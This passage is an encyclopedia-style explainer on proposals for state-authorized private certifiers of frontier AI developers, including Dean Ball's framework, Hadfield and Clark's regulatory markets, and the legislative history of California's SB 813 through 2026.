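# State-authorized private certifiers for frontier AI developers

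## What a state-authorized private certifier is

A state-authorized private certifier is a private body that the government permits to check whether an AI developer, or one of its systems, meets a safety standard. Under the proposals to create such certifiers, a developer that passes gains some protection when people sue it over harm from its AI. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the best-known version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, a California bill built on the same idea. California enacted SB 813 in September 2026, after legislators had removed most of the legal protection. The law creates a voluntary state credential for AI auditors and gives the developers who hire them almost no protection in court (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

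SB 813 called certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) in 2025 and independent verification organizations (IVOs) from January 2026. Designation, which Ball calls licensing, is the state's authorization of a certifier. Certification is the certifier's finding that a developer or system meets its standard. A designation concerns the certifier's competence and independence, so granting one does not mean the state vouches for any AI system.

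### Frontier developers in California law

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the National Law Review, California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a large model that can underlie many different products) using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These definitions reflect a concern about catastrophic risk, which the statute, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than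 $1 billion in damage.

Ball's paper and the first version of SB 813 to include certifiers both date from the spring of 2025, after one California safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and before another, SB 53, passed. SB 1047 (2024) would have required developers of powerful models to adopt safeguards against critical harms, overseen by a new state body. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. SB 53, the source of the definitions above, requires large frontier developers to publish the safety framework they follow, as the Office of Governor Newsom announced in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Its drafters had dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly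 Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so developers do not have to let an outsider check the practices they describe.

### The bargain in four steps

The certifier proposals would fill that gap by an exchange:

1. The state designates one or more private bodies as certifiers.
2. A developer volunteers for certification. No law compels it to.
3. The certifier audits the developer's system and safety practices against its standard.
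4. If the developer passes, it gains protection from certain lawsuits for as long as the certification stands.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), described how certification would have worked under the March 2025 version of SB 813. An applicant would submit a plan to the state's attorney general. The plan had to describe how the applicant would audit and how it would address the risks of cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act on their own or escape their developer's control. It also had to state how long a certification would last and which kinds of model update would require a new one. The attorney general would consider the plan, the staff's qualifications and the applicant's independence from the AI industry, but could not change the plan. A designation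 would last three years, though the attorney general could revoke it sooner, for instance if the certifier systematically departed from its plan or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. The certifier had to withdraw certification from any model or application that did not meet its requirements. Anyone whose AI was in use in California could seek certification, not only frontier developers.

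The developer opens its work to outsiders and gains a more predictable legal position. The state gets expert inspection without having to employ the experts, and Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, argued that independent specialists could keep standards current as the technology changes. Any legal protection the developer gains reduces the chance that people injured by AI systems will be compensated, and nobody consults them. The committee doubted that certification had to include this protection, suggesting that it might be worth having simply for the trust it would earn from customers and government purchasing officers.

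### An existing example: the laboratories that OSHA recognizes

Other fields have long used private certification under state authority. With limited exceptions, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, lets employers use certain kinds of equipment only if a private laboratory it recognizes has certified them. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirement covers 39 types of product, including many kinds of electrical equipment. OSHA set up the program in 1988 and recognized the first laboratory a year later.

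A laboratory that wants recognition applies to OSHA, pays for the review and generally receives an on-site assessment. OSHA then publishes a preliminary finding, gives the public 30 days to comment, and decides. The federal rule *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory*, published in the eCFR, requires a laboratory to have suitable equipment and trained staff, inspect production runs at the factory, and be completely independent of manufacturers and of the employers who use the products. Recognition lasts five years, and OSHA audits the laboratories in the meantime. Many of the test standards come from outside bodies such as the American National Standards Institute, and OSHA writes none of them. A manufacturer asks one or more laboratories for a price, submits samples and documents, and may put the laboratory's mark on its product if the product passes.

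OSHA's recognition of a laboratory is not an endorsement of the equipment the laboratory certifies. When OSHA renewed one laboratory's recognition, in *Curtis-Straus LLC*, it stated that recognition does not delegate government authority.

Here too the state designates and a private body tests, but the incentive is different. OSHA has authority only over employers and cannot order a manufacturer to have anything tested, but manufacturers seek the mark because their customers need it. The mark does not shield them from lawsuits. Section 4 of the federal workplace-safety statute, in OSHA's *Applicability of This Act*, leaves employers' liability for injuries at work unchanged. For most products, a manufacturer's compliance with every applicable law and mandatory standard is not an absolute defense in a product liability case, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Using Standards to Defend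 the Product*. The law firm Butler, in *Underwriting Laboratories Exploring The Forgotten Island in the Litigation Seas* (2006), gave litigators similar advice about Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best known of the testing laboratories. A product with the UL mark is "not necessarily shielded from liability", and a lawyer should subpoena the laboratory's files to see, among other things, whether the product's components are identical to the ones UL tested. If the product hurts somebody, the mark and those files become evidence. Both sources are practitioners' guides, not surveys of the case law, but they agree that meeting a standard does not guarantee protection from liability.

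### Negligence and the standard of care

The effect of a shield depends on the law that would apply without it. In California, the default rule is section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injuries on themselves. Lawyers call this kind of fault negligence, and the Judicial Council of California lists its three elements in *CACI No. 400. Negligence*: the defendant had a legal duty to use due care, the defendant breached that duty, and the breach caused the injury.

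Whether there was a breach depends on the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2024), which judges read to juries, says that a person is negligent if they do something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something that a reasonably careful person would do. The standard is constant, but the amount of care it calls for varies with the risk. Courts mostly leave the standard this general, although a statute, a regulation or earlier decisions can settle what counts as proper conduct in a particular situation.

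Frontier AI is young, so a jury would have few earlier decisions to go on. A developer has to guess how much red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) a jury would think a reasonably careful developer does before release, and when such a developer should hold a model back. The jury might decide this years later, after something has gone badly wrong. Certification would let the developer learn in advance what an expert body expects, and the legal protection would give it some assurance that a court will respect that body's judgment.

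The case against protecting certified developers from liability is that it weakens two purposes of liability that the Senate committee named. Liability gives injured people some recourse, and the risk of it gives everyone else a reason to take care beforehand. How much the protection weakens these purposes depends on its legal form.

### Three strengths of protection

Suppose a company runs a fleet of self-driving cars on a certified AI application (an example adapted from the committee's). One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the pedestrian's family sues the application's developer for negligence.

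The certification may give the developer a full defense. A safe harbor is a rule that shields a party from a given kind of liability if it meets stated conditions. In court, such a rule can take the form of an affirmative defense, which is a fact that defeats the claim if the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. If the developer proves that the certification was in force when the accident happened, the family loses, however careless the developer was. The March 2025 version of SB 813 worked this way, with an exception only for intentional misconduct. It also protected the operator of the fleet. In the committee's version of the example, the operator had noticed serious safety problems and sent the cars out anyway, but the family still could not recover from either company.

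A rebuttable presumption is weaker than the full defense. Under it, the court must conclude that the developer took due care unless the other side brings evidence to the contrary. If the family has no such evidence, it loses. If it can produce, say, internal messages in which engineers discuss a fault in the braking, it may overcome the presumption, and the case then proceeds much like any other negligence suit. In April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the full defense with a rebuttable presumption for developers only.

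At its weakest, the certification is only evidence, which the jury weighs along with the other evidence. The enacted SB 813 goes no further. It makes an audit that follows a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. Such a provision may add little to what courts already do. Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the 2025 bill, argued that if a certifier set meaningful standards, a company could defend itself by pointing to its compliance with them and would not need a special defense.

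Protections differ in scope, meaning the range of claims they cover, as well as in strength. Ball would protect developers from tort liability (liability for civil wrongs such as negligence) when customers misuse their models. SB 813 in 2025 covered claims for personal injury and property damage in general. A comparison of two proposals has to consider both scope and strength, because a full defense against a narrow class of claims could leave a developer more exposed than a presumption that applied to nearly all claims.

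### Three worries

Critics of the scheme have three main worries, all of which appear in the Senate committee's April 2025 analysis. The first is capture, in which a certifier comes to serve the industry it should be checking. The second is a race to the bottom, in which certifiers lower their standards to win clients who prefer an easy pass. The third is vagueness. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the 2025 bill lacked objective criteria for phrases it relied on, such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk". In August 2026, weeks before SB 813 became law, the software industry group BSA was still objecting that the bill set few objective minimum qualifications for certifiers.

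## How the main proposals are designed

The leading designs for private certifiers derive from an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call regulatory markets. They first proposed it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). *Regulatory Markets* (2023) developed it into a full proposal, in which governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. Ball counts that paper among his main inspirations, but in his design participation is voluntary and companies that take part get legal protection in return.

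### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark began from two weaknesses in how governments regulate AI. Legislatures and agencies lack the technical skill to turn legal aims into requirements that engineers can follow, and they move slowly. Most governments have therefore left the details to standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which have the skill but do not answer to the public. Most of the experts who write an ISO standard work for companies that will adopt it. This did little harm when the standards covered screw threads or steam boilers, because people agreed on the goal. AI standards involve questions on which people disagree. For example, a 2021 ISO report offers statistical measures of bias in AI systems, whereas elsewhere in the economy regulators, judges and juries decide what counts as discrimination, and the public can hold them to account,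 at least indirectly.

Under the proposed remedy, a government decides what regulation should achieve and private regulators work out how to achieve it. The government may state the outcome as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. A private regulator earns its license by showing that its methods produce the outcome. The government licenses several regulators in each field, and every company in the field must sign a contract with one of them but may switch to another. The contract, backed by the state, lets the regulator impose requirements and collect fines, so it has more power than a certifier that can only grant or refuse a certificate. The government monitors the results, and if the cars under one regulator crash too often, it can suspend, attach conditions to or revoke that regulator's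 license.

Companies are supposed to choose among licensed private regulators on price and efficiency. They cannot choose a lower level of safety, because every regulator has to achieve the same outcome. This holds only if the government can measure that outcome. Otherwise, a company can easily present a lax regulator as an efficient one.

Hadfield and Clark wanted a market mainly because they expected it to produce better regulatory tools. A private regulator of self-driving cars might demand access to the cars' data and use machine learning to spot risky driving before anyone crashes. It might even develop a way to alter the cars' software itself. Even if governments could hire the best engineers, Hadfield and Clark doubted that those engineers would invent such tools, because public agencies give their staff little incentive to innovate and are not set up to take financial risks. AI companies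 do invent tools such as red teaming, but to serve goals that their managers set. If the law required every company to buy regulation, outside inventors would have paying customers. Investors would then fund them, and some of the engineers who know AI systems best would leave the developers to found regulators.

Hadfield and Clark had a precedent in finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments imposed new reporting and stress-testing rules on banks, which bought automated systems, largely from private vendors, to cope with them. This is good evidence that compulsory rules can create a market for regulatory tools, but weaker evidence that private firms can devise the rules, because the vendors mostly automated requirements that governments had already written. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged that translating a government's goals into technical requirements, as they wanted vendors to do, would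 be a further step. The precedent also offers little support for a voluntary scheme, since the banks bought the tools because the rules were compulsory.

For frontier AI, Hadfield and Clark worked through the risk that someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would award licenses based on whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model, even under skilled attack, does not make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce toxins on an official list. The panel would decide what "high confidence" means, reassess the licensed companies often at first, and add more specific measurements as it learned. Hadfield and Clark expected nonprofits that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, either to raise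 enough philanthropic money to compete for the business or to become companies and seek investors.

A government can count car crashes and trace them to a regulator, but it cannot count the attacks that a good regulator prevented, and it would not want to wait for an attack to identify a bad one. The "outcome" in this example is therefore a panel's opinion of the regulator's methods, which weakens the distinction between goals and methods on which the whole proposal rests.

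The scheme might be more useful to companies that sell in many countries. Suppose seven private regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on systems in use, and one convenes jury-like panels of people. One country licenses all seven, while another distrusts the panels and licenses only the other six. A developer can pick a regulator licensed in every country where it wants to sell. The countries don't have to agree on a common rule, and each can still set its own demographic targets.

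Hadfield and Clark identify several problems with their proposal. Where only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, there may be too few customers to support competing regulators. Regulators could help their clients cheat. Governments could neglect their oversight, as they did with the credit rating agencies before 2008 and with Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. A government would also still have to hire its own technical experts to judge the private regulators. But they argue that oversight would take less effort, because an agency might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. Frontier AI offers no such saving, because it has so few developers that the state might end up overseeing as many regulators as companies.

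### Ball's framework

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license certifiers. In the federal version, some seats would go to officials with expertise in AI, such as the directors of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Congress and the president would appoint the other members, ideally from outside government. A state could instead reserve seats for its attorney general and the heads of its public research universities. Ball would prefer Congress to act, so that one rule applies nationwide, but he wants certifiers to work across state lines so that states could adopt the scheme without creating a patchwork of rules.

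An applicant for a license must show technical and legal credibility and independence from industry. The commission's review would focus on whether the applicant has the technical ability to carry out the certifications it proposes, with the aim of preventing physical harm and loss of property. Ball would have the statute forbid the commission from considering anything else. This prohibition is in tension with the independence requirement, because independence is not a technical matter. A commission that took the prohibition literally might have trouble rejecting a skilled applicant with close ties to the developers.

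Once licensed, a certifier publishes technical standards for safety and security. A developer that opts in has to meet them, and the certifier audits it once a year. Ball puts few restrictions on how certifiers do this. In return for meeting the standards, the developer is protected from tort suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, a kind of harm that he thinks courts handle badly. A year is a long time between audits of companies that, Ball says, update their models almost weekly. Certifiers might use AI agents to monitor developers between audits. Ball expects them to develop this kind of automated monitoring, along with AI systems that write new tests for other AI systems.

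Under Ball's proposal, a developer loses the protection if it has behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, meaning carelessness far beyond the ordinary. If a developer misses a flaw in its safeguards that a careful rival would have caught, and a criminal exploits it, that is ordinary negligence and the developer keeps its protection. If its engineers had found the flaw and the company released the model anyway, a court might well call this reckless. If the company hid the flaw from its certifier, that is deceit. These exceptions are broader than those in the March 2025 version of SB 813, which has only one, for intentional misconduct.

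Under Ball's proposal, a certifier can end a developer's protection if the developer does not comply with its standards. The commission audits each certifier periodically and decides whether to renew its license. It can also revoke the license at any time if it finds that the certifier has been negligent, for instance by ignoring a developer's violations. All the developers that the certifier oversees then lose their protection, which Ball intends as a deterrent to choosing a lenient certifier. In *Putting Private Governance into Action*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explained that developers can also withdraw whenever they like but lose their protection if they do, and he called the arrangement "all upside" for them.

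### Why Ball built it this way

Most proposals to regulate frontier AI apply to models above some technical threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California law. Ball thinks models are a poor target for regulation because the frontier moves. A threshold that covers only the largest companies' models today will in a few years cover those of small firms that cannot afford to comply. It may also miss frontier models. When developers found that additional training after the main training run could make models much better at reasoning, some of the resulting systems were plainly at the frontier but fell outside thresholds that legislators had set earlier. If researchers succeed in building models that keep learning while in use, it will be hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

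A company is easier to identify than a model, and certifying the company lets a certifier also examine the models it uses only internally, its research practices and its general approach to security. Ball compares the services of frontier developers to infrastructure, which needs continual attention rather than a single inspection before launch. But a customer learns less from a company's certificate about the particular model it is buying. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, certificates would instead have covered individual models and applications.

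Ball prefers several certifiers because he distrusts monopoly. He argues that a single regulator tends to add rules and costs over time, and that a rival certifier would check that tendency. Rivals could also try different methods while nobody knows which ones work, and they could specialize. He imagines one certifier for startups that build agents on other companies' models and another for open-weight models (those that anyone can download and modify). He also mentions one for robotics, although he says elsewhere that his framework is not meant for robots.

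Ball would let the commission investigate and issue or revoke licenses, but he would not give it broad authority to make rules, because he fears that its mission would grow and that politicians would interfere. His argument draws on public choice economics, which studies officials, lobbyists and politicians as people with interests of their own. AI threatens the income of doctors, lawyers, teachers, bankers and media companies, all of whom lobby well. A central regulator would give these groups a single place to press for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball accepts their right to argue their case, but he wants them to do so before a legislature.

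Because the commission in Ball's proposal would have no rulemaking power, it could not set detailed goals for the certifiers. The statute would name the harms to prevent, and the certifiers would write the standards. Ball differs from Hadfield and Clark more seriously here than over compulsion. They insisted that government choose the outcomes because they thought private experts should not make public choices. Ball allows for this only later, suggesting that lawmakers could set numerical targets for certifiers once there are data on real incidents.

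Ball's plan covers only physical harm and loss of property. This partly avoids disputes over values, since everybody opposes harms like a boiler explosion, and it leaves out contested questions such as what counts as bias. But people who agree that a harm is bad can still disagree about how much risk of it to accept for the sake of a useful product. Certifiers would make that decision while competing for business from the companies that sell the product.

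### The designs compared

Fathom, a nonprofit, has backed two versions of the idea. In the March 2025 version, multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) would write their own plans. The later version, which uses independent verification organizations (IVOs), is closer to Hadfield and Clark's design. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed organizations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies opt in.

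| | Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Private governance (Ball) | MROs (SB 813, March 2025) | IVOs (Fathom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory, with a choice of regulator | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Who sets the goal | Government | Certifiers, within a statute aimed at physical harm and property loss | Certifiers, in plans that had to address risks listed in the bill | Government |
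| Object of certification | Any system or conduct that affects the outcome | The company, including its models and practices | A model or application | AI systems |
| What the developer gains | Access to the market | Protection from tort suits over misuse by others | A full defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | A signal of trust and "legal clarity" |

Fathom's design descends from Hadfield and Clark's, and Hadfield gave the opening talk at Fathom's workshop on IVOs in Paris in February 2026, according to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Gabriel Weil's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) treats all these designs as one family, in which the state sets the outcomes and licensed bodies compete to certify developers against them. This description fits Hadfield and Clark's design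 and Fathom's, but it fits Ball's less well, because Ball leaves the standards to the certifiers, at least at first. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would rather require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers have their own money at stake in judging the risk.

### The case for private certifiers

Ball's most general argument, made in *On Private Governance* in Hyperdimensional, is that the first rules for AI will probably be wrong and will need repeated changes. He wrote that nobody yet knows how to formally evaluate the safety or reliability of AI systems, and that people can describe their goals for AI only in vague terms. Ball does not want governments to make these changes, because citizens need stable and predictable rules from a body that can imprison them and seize their property. A private body has no such powers, so it can experiment with less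 danger. He admitted that this means trusting the AI field, including the industry, to take some part in governing itself, and he also asked for transparency rules and government oversight.

He illustrated the point with the crew of a spaceship on its way to colonize Mars, who would be foolish to spend the voyage designing a system of environmental permits. A reader commented on the essay that permits can wait only because neglecting them will not kill the crew, whereas some proposed AI rules are meant to keep people alive. This is a good objection. Not knowing how to prevent a disaster is a reason to experiment, but whether developers should be free to opt out is a separate question.

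Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator, even if both parties wanted one. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls on advanced AI chips. The controls have often had bipartisan support, but the bureau is still short of money and uses outdated computer systems. He thinks philanthropists and other private funders would pay for certifiers. He may be right, but his commission would still need money from Congress or a state legislature to investigate the certifiers. Ball does not claim that governments cannot hire good people, since by most accounts the American and British AI safety institutes recruited able staff.

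He also thinks developers would tell a private body more than they would tell a government agency. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to exchange even safety information directly, so they need an intermediary. They might withhold information from an agency that could use it against them or pass it to another agency. The Frontier Model Forum already arranges some such sharing among frontier developers.

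Ball draws four further advantages from institutional economics. Private parties can agree on rules, monitor them and enforce them more cheaply than a government agency can. A specialized certifier with good technology will know more about what a developer is doing. Different certifiers can serve different parts of a varied industry. And a certificate will help developers sell to businesses, especially in regulated industries, so the threat of losing it may matter more to them than an ordinary fine. These are theoretical predictions that nobody has yet tested on AI. The last one is also in tension with the rest of his design, because if a certificate is worth that much to a developer's reputation, the developer has a reason to seek it without any protection from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee made this point about SB 813.

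Supporters cite historical examples as evidence. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* cites the American railroads, which used a private body, the General Time Convention, to agree on time zones, track gauges and signaling. It also cites the stock exchanges, which Congress allowed to keep regulating themselves after the crash of 1929, under the oversight of the new Securities and Exchange Commission. Fathom, which has an interest as the sponsor of SB 813, concludes that private governance "simply works". The railroad example does not support so broad a conclusion, because every railroad gained from running on the same time as its neighbors and so had a reason to keep to the agreement. A developer that spends months on safety tests while its rivals skip them may gain nothing. Hadfield and Clark made a similar distinction between standards for screw threads and steel rails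 and standards with a public interest at stake. The exchanges are the better parallel, because a public agency oversaw them.

Market-based approaches to AI governance can involve different degrees of state compulsion. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025), which examines tools for measuring, pricing and reducing AI risks, treats Hadfield and Clark's plan as one possible framework for them. The options it describes range from complete self-governance to government mandates with punitive enforcement.

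### Brundage's exchange with Ball, and Ball's work in 2026

Miles Brundage, a former senior adviser at OpenAI, thought Ball's proposal had many appealing properties and might have a chance in the political climate of the time. Soon after Ball published it, Brundage commented on a shared copy of the post instead of writing a formal reply, and Ball answered some of the comments. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage wrote that the exchange had reached no conclusion. After reading Ball's thoughtful replies, he was not sure he endorsed everything he had said himself, and he had further responses that he had not found time to write.

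Ball then joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as the Washington Examiner reported in *AI governance at a crossroads*. By January 2026 he was one of more than two dozen authors, including Brundage and Weil, of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which examines rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. The paper shares the attention to the company as a whole in Ball's 2025 framework, but with so many authors it is not a restatement of that framework. Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for the same shift from single models to the organizations that build them, as Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed in *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage*.

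According to Weil, Ball likens private governance to the supervision of banks. In the 2025 framework, Ball had already written that governing frontier developers would probably need a "macroprudential" approach, a term from finance for protecting the whole system rather than any one bank. Unlike bank supervision, however, the proposed scheme is voluntary.

### Leicht's doubts about national security

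Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, agrees with Ball that markets should lead the development of AI, and he calls the framework a strong proposal. But he doubts that it would last once governments saw frontier AI as a strategic asset. His *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'* describes two ways it could fail.

Governments might exempt the most important models. A developer working closely with the government could argue that a certifier might leak its secrets, or that certification would slow it down in a race with foreign rivals. These objections are much easier to make against a private certifier than against a government inspector, so private governance is especially open to such exemptions. If enough developers obtained them, most of the important work would go on under the government's own oversight. Leicht thought it might be worse if only a few favored developers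 escaped the certifiers' standards while their competitors still bore the cost of complying.

The government could instead require certifiers to protect themselves against espionage as thoroughly as the developers do. Leicht preferred this, but recognized that it would damage the competition that Ball relies on. A new certifier would have to pay for expensive security and satisfy the government that it was adequate before taking on its first frontier client, so established certifiers would face less pressure from newcomers. The government could also quietly choose which certifiers exist, the kind of influence Ball tried to prevent by confining the commission to narrow questions.

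Ball's framework offers a partial answer. He would like certification to encourage several safeguards, including giving models to the government before release for tests of national security risks. A certifier could check that a developer had done this without seeing the results. Governments also clear private contractors to handle secret material, so secrets can be protected without an exemption. But clearance takes money and official approval, which brings back the problem with new entrants. The framework also would not stop a government from exempting a developer it wanted to help.

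Leicht also considered a developer that believes it is about to release something that will transform the world. Such a company may not care about lawsuits that would come years later, in a world it expects to be unrecognizable, so it has little reason to stay certified. Because Ball's proposal lets developers withdraw at any time, the company could leave just before the release and lose only a protection it no longer valued. Leicht accepted that such cases may be rare, but he thought they included many of the worst outcomes. Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires developers to have a regulator at all times, even though they can switch between regulators.

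He argued that the government would need to keep the ability to intervene before a release in these cases, and that it could recognize a dangerous model only by studying ordinary ones, which the certifiers would already be doing. He could accept the duplication, but he was more worried that politicians would see no reason to fund the government's work when certifiers were handling the daily work, and that the government would gradually lose its own expertise. An article in The Dispatch made the same argument and added that lawmakers might grow complacent and lose touch with the technology.

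Leicht and The Dispatch both saw a similar problem with liability law. Developers will volunteer for certification only if they fear the liability they would face without it, so supporters of the scheme have a reason to leave liability law as burdensome as Ball says it is. Other new industries, which would have no certifiers of their own, would continue to bear that burden. Hadfield and Clark's proposal avoids this problem too, because it requires companies to take part and so does not depend on the threat of lawsuits to recruit them.

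## How California's SB 813 changed from a liability shield to a credential for auditors

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On March 26 he replaced that text with the scheme for certifiers, which the bill then called MROs. Legislators amended the bill seven more times before Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. By then it dealt mainly with who is fit to audit an AI system. The table shows the main versions, whose texts CalMatters has collected.

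| Text | Who designates the certifier | What the certifier examines | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | AI models and applications, and possibly developers too (the wording was unclear) | A full defense to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney general | AI models and applications | A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
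| January 5, 2026 | A new state commission | AI models and applications | Nothing in court |
| June 16, 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | AI systems and models, against an advanced safety standard | Nothing in court until July 2, when an amendment made an audit relevant evidence |
| August 24, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | The risks of AI systems and models | An audit is relevant evidence |
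| September 9, 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | The risks of AI systems and models | An audit is relevant evidence |

### The shield in 2025

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on April 29, 2025. Its staff argued in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that a developer with a certificate and a full defense would have little financial reason to keep looking for new dangers. A company that deployed someone else's certified system would have a reason not to look, because knowing of a danger might turn an accident into intentional misconduct. Staff compared the bill unfavorably with SB 1047, the safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard for developers' conduct, whereas SB 813 in effect set a maximum, since a developer that did just enough to keep its certificate would owe nothing for the harm that followed.

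The staff also had doubts about the state's role. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO, and a coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that this seemed to apply even if no applicant was good enough. The bill did not explain how the attorney general would monitor an MRO after designating it, beyond reading the MRO's annual report and its audit of its own independence.

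McNerney answered these concerns with amendments that replaced the full defense with the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. They also made clear that MROs would certify particular models and applications, not companies or people. The attorney general would have to write regulations on conflicts of interest and on the minimum contents of an MRO's plan, and could charge fees to cover the cost. The committee approved the amended bill by 10 votes to 0, with three members not voting, and the new text appeared on May 1.

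The bill then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills will cost the state. Its staff expected unknown but potentially significant costs for the Department of Justice. They also warned of costs to the courts, because the presumption might encourage people to bring claims they would otherwise have dropped and might make cases more complex. The prediction of more lawsuits is odd, since the presumption favors the defendant. But arguments over whether a plaintiff had overcome it could well have lengthened trials, and a day in court costs about $10,500 in staff time.

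On May 12 the committee placed SB 813 on its suspense file, where it sets costly bills aside to decide on together. On May 23 the committee held the bill, stopping it for the rest of the year. The official history does not include a reason.

### The January 2026 rewrite

McNerney brought SB 813 back on January 5, 2026, with a new structure, and renamed the certifiers IVOs. The amendment removed the presumption by striking the whole section on lawsuits, and the text as amended in June does not include that section. The Senate floor analysis of August 30, 2026, can mislead on this point because it reprints the 2025 cost estimate, which refers to MROs and a rebuttable presumption, though the bill no longer had either.

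For more than five months, the bill had no provision on lawsuits. The June text then added that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable. The July text added the sentence that makes an audit relevant evidence, which applies to audits under a quite different scheme. The protection therefore did not shrink gradually from a defense to a presumption to a piece of evidence.

In January the bill moved the power to designate IVOs from the attorney general to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained in 2025 that the attorney general's office was the wrong place for technical judgments. The commission would have eight members, including people who understood frontier AI and small AI companies, representatives of workers and civil society, the attorney general and the state's director of emergency services. Commissioners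 could not work for a company that developed or deployed AI, could own shares in AI companies only through funds, and would have to wait a year after leaving before taking a job with an IVO.

An applicant still wrote its own plan, and the commission still could not change it. The plan now covered whichever risks the applicant was expert in, and no longer had to cover the 2025 list of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For each risk, the applicant had to propose a definition of acceptable risk, a way of measuring it, and a target. In Fathom's own design, government sets the outcomes. The January text did not go that far, because it had the applicant propose them and let the commission judge only whether the plan as a whole was good enough.

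A developer that passed would have received only a certificate, whose value would have depended on customers. The commission would also have recommended requirements for the state's own AI purchases, which might eventually have given the certificate some commercial value, but nothing in the bill guaranteed this. The Senate Appropriations Committee passed this version 5 to 2 on January 22, and the full Senate passed it 31 to 7 on January 27.

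### Two levels of standard

In the Assembly, McNerney joined forces with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired its Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and had her own bill on AI auditors, AB 1405. His amendments of June 16 gave the commission a much larger task. It would now write the standards itself, at two levels:

- A minimum compliance standard would let an auditor decide whether an AI system met the requirements of state law.
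- An advanced safety standard would let an auditor decide whether a system substantially exceeded those requirements and followed emerging best practice.

For example, California law already requires the operator of a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Under a minimum standard, an auditor might check that the operator had such a protocol and that it worked. Under an advanced standard, the auditor might check whether the operator did much more for those users than the law required. Any qualified auditor could have carried out the minimum check. IVOs would have handled the advanced one, which is why the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called them "super-auditors".

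This reversed Ball's design, in which the commission would have had no power to make rules. The June commission's main job was to write standards for the IVOs to apply. Outside experts could submit their own advanced standards, but only for the commission to evaluate.

The June text also changed the membership. The January text had barred anyone employed by an AI company, but the June text reserved two of seven seats for representatives of businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The other seats went to an academic who had studied AI safety, representatives of civil society and of workers, an accounting official, and the attorney general. The governor would have appointed five of the seven members. Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected to giving the governor so many appointments, and in July McNerney agreed to let the speaker of the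 Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee choose one member each.

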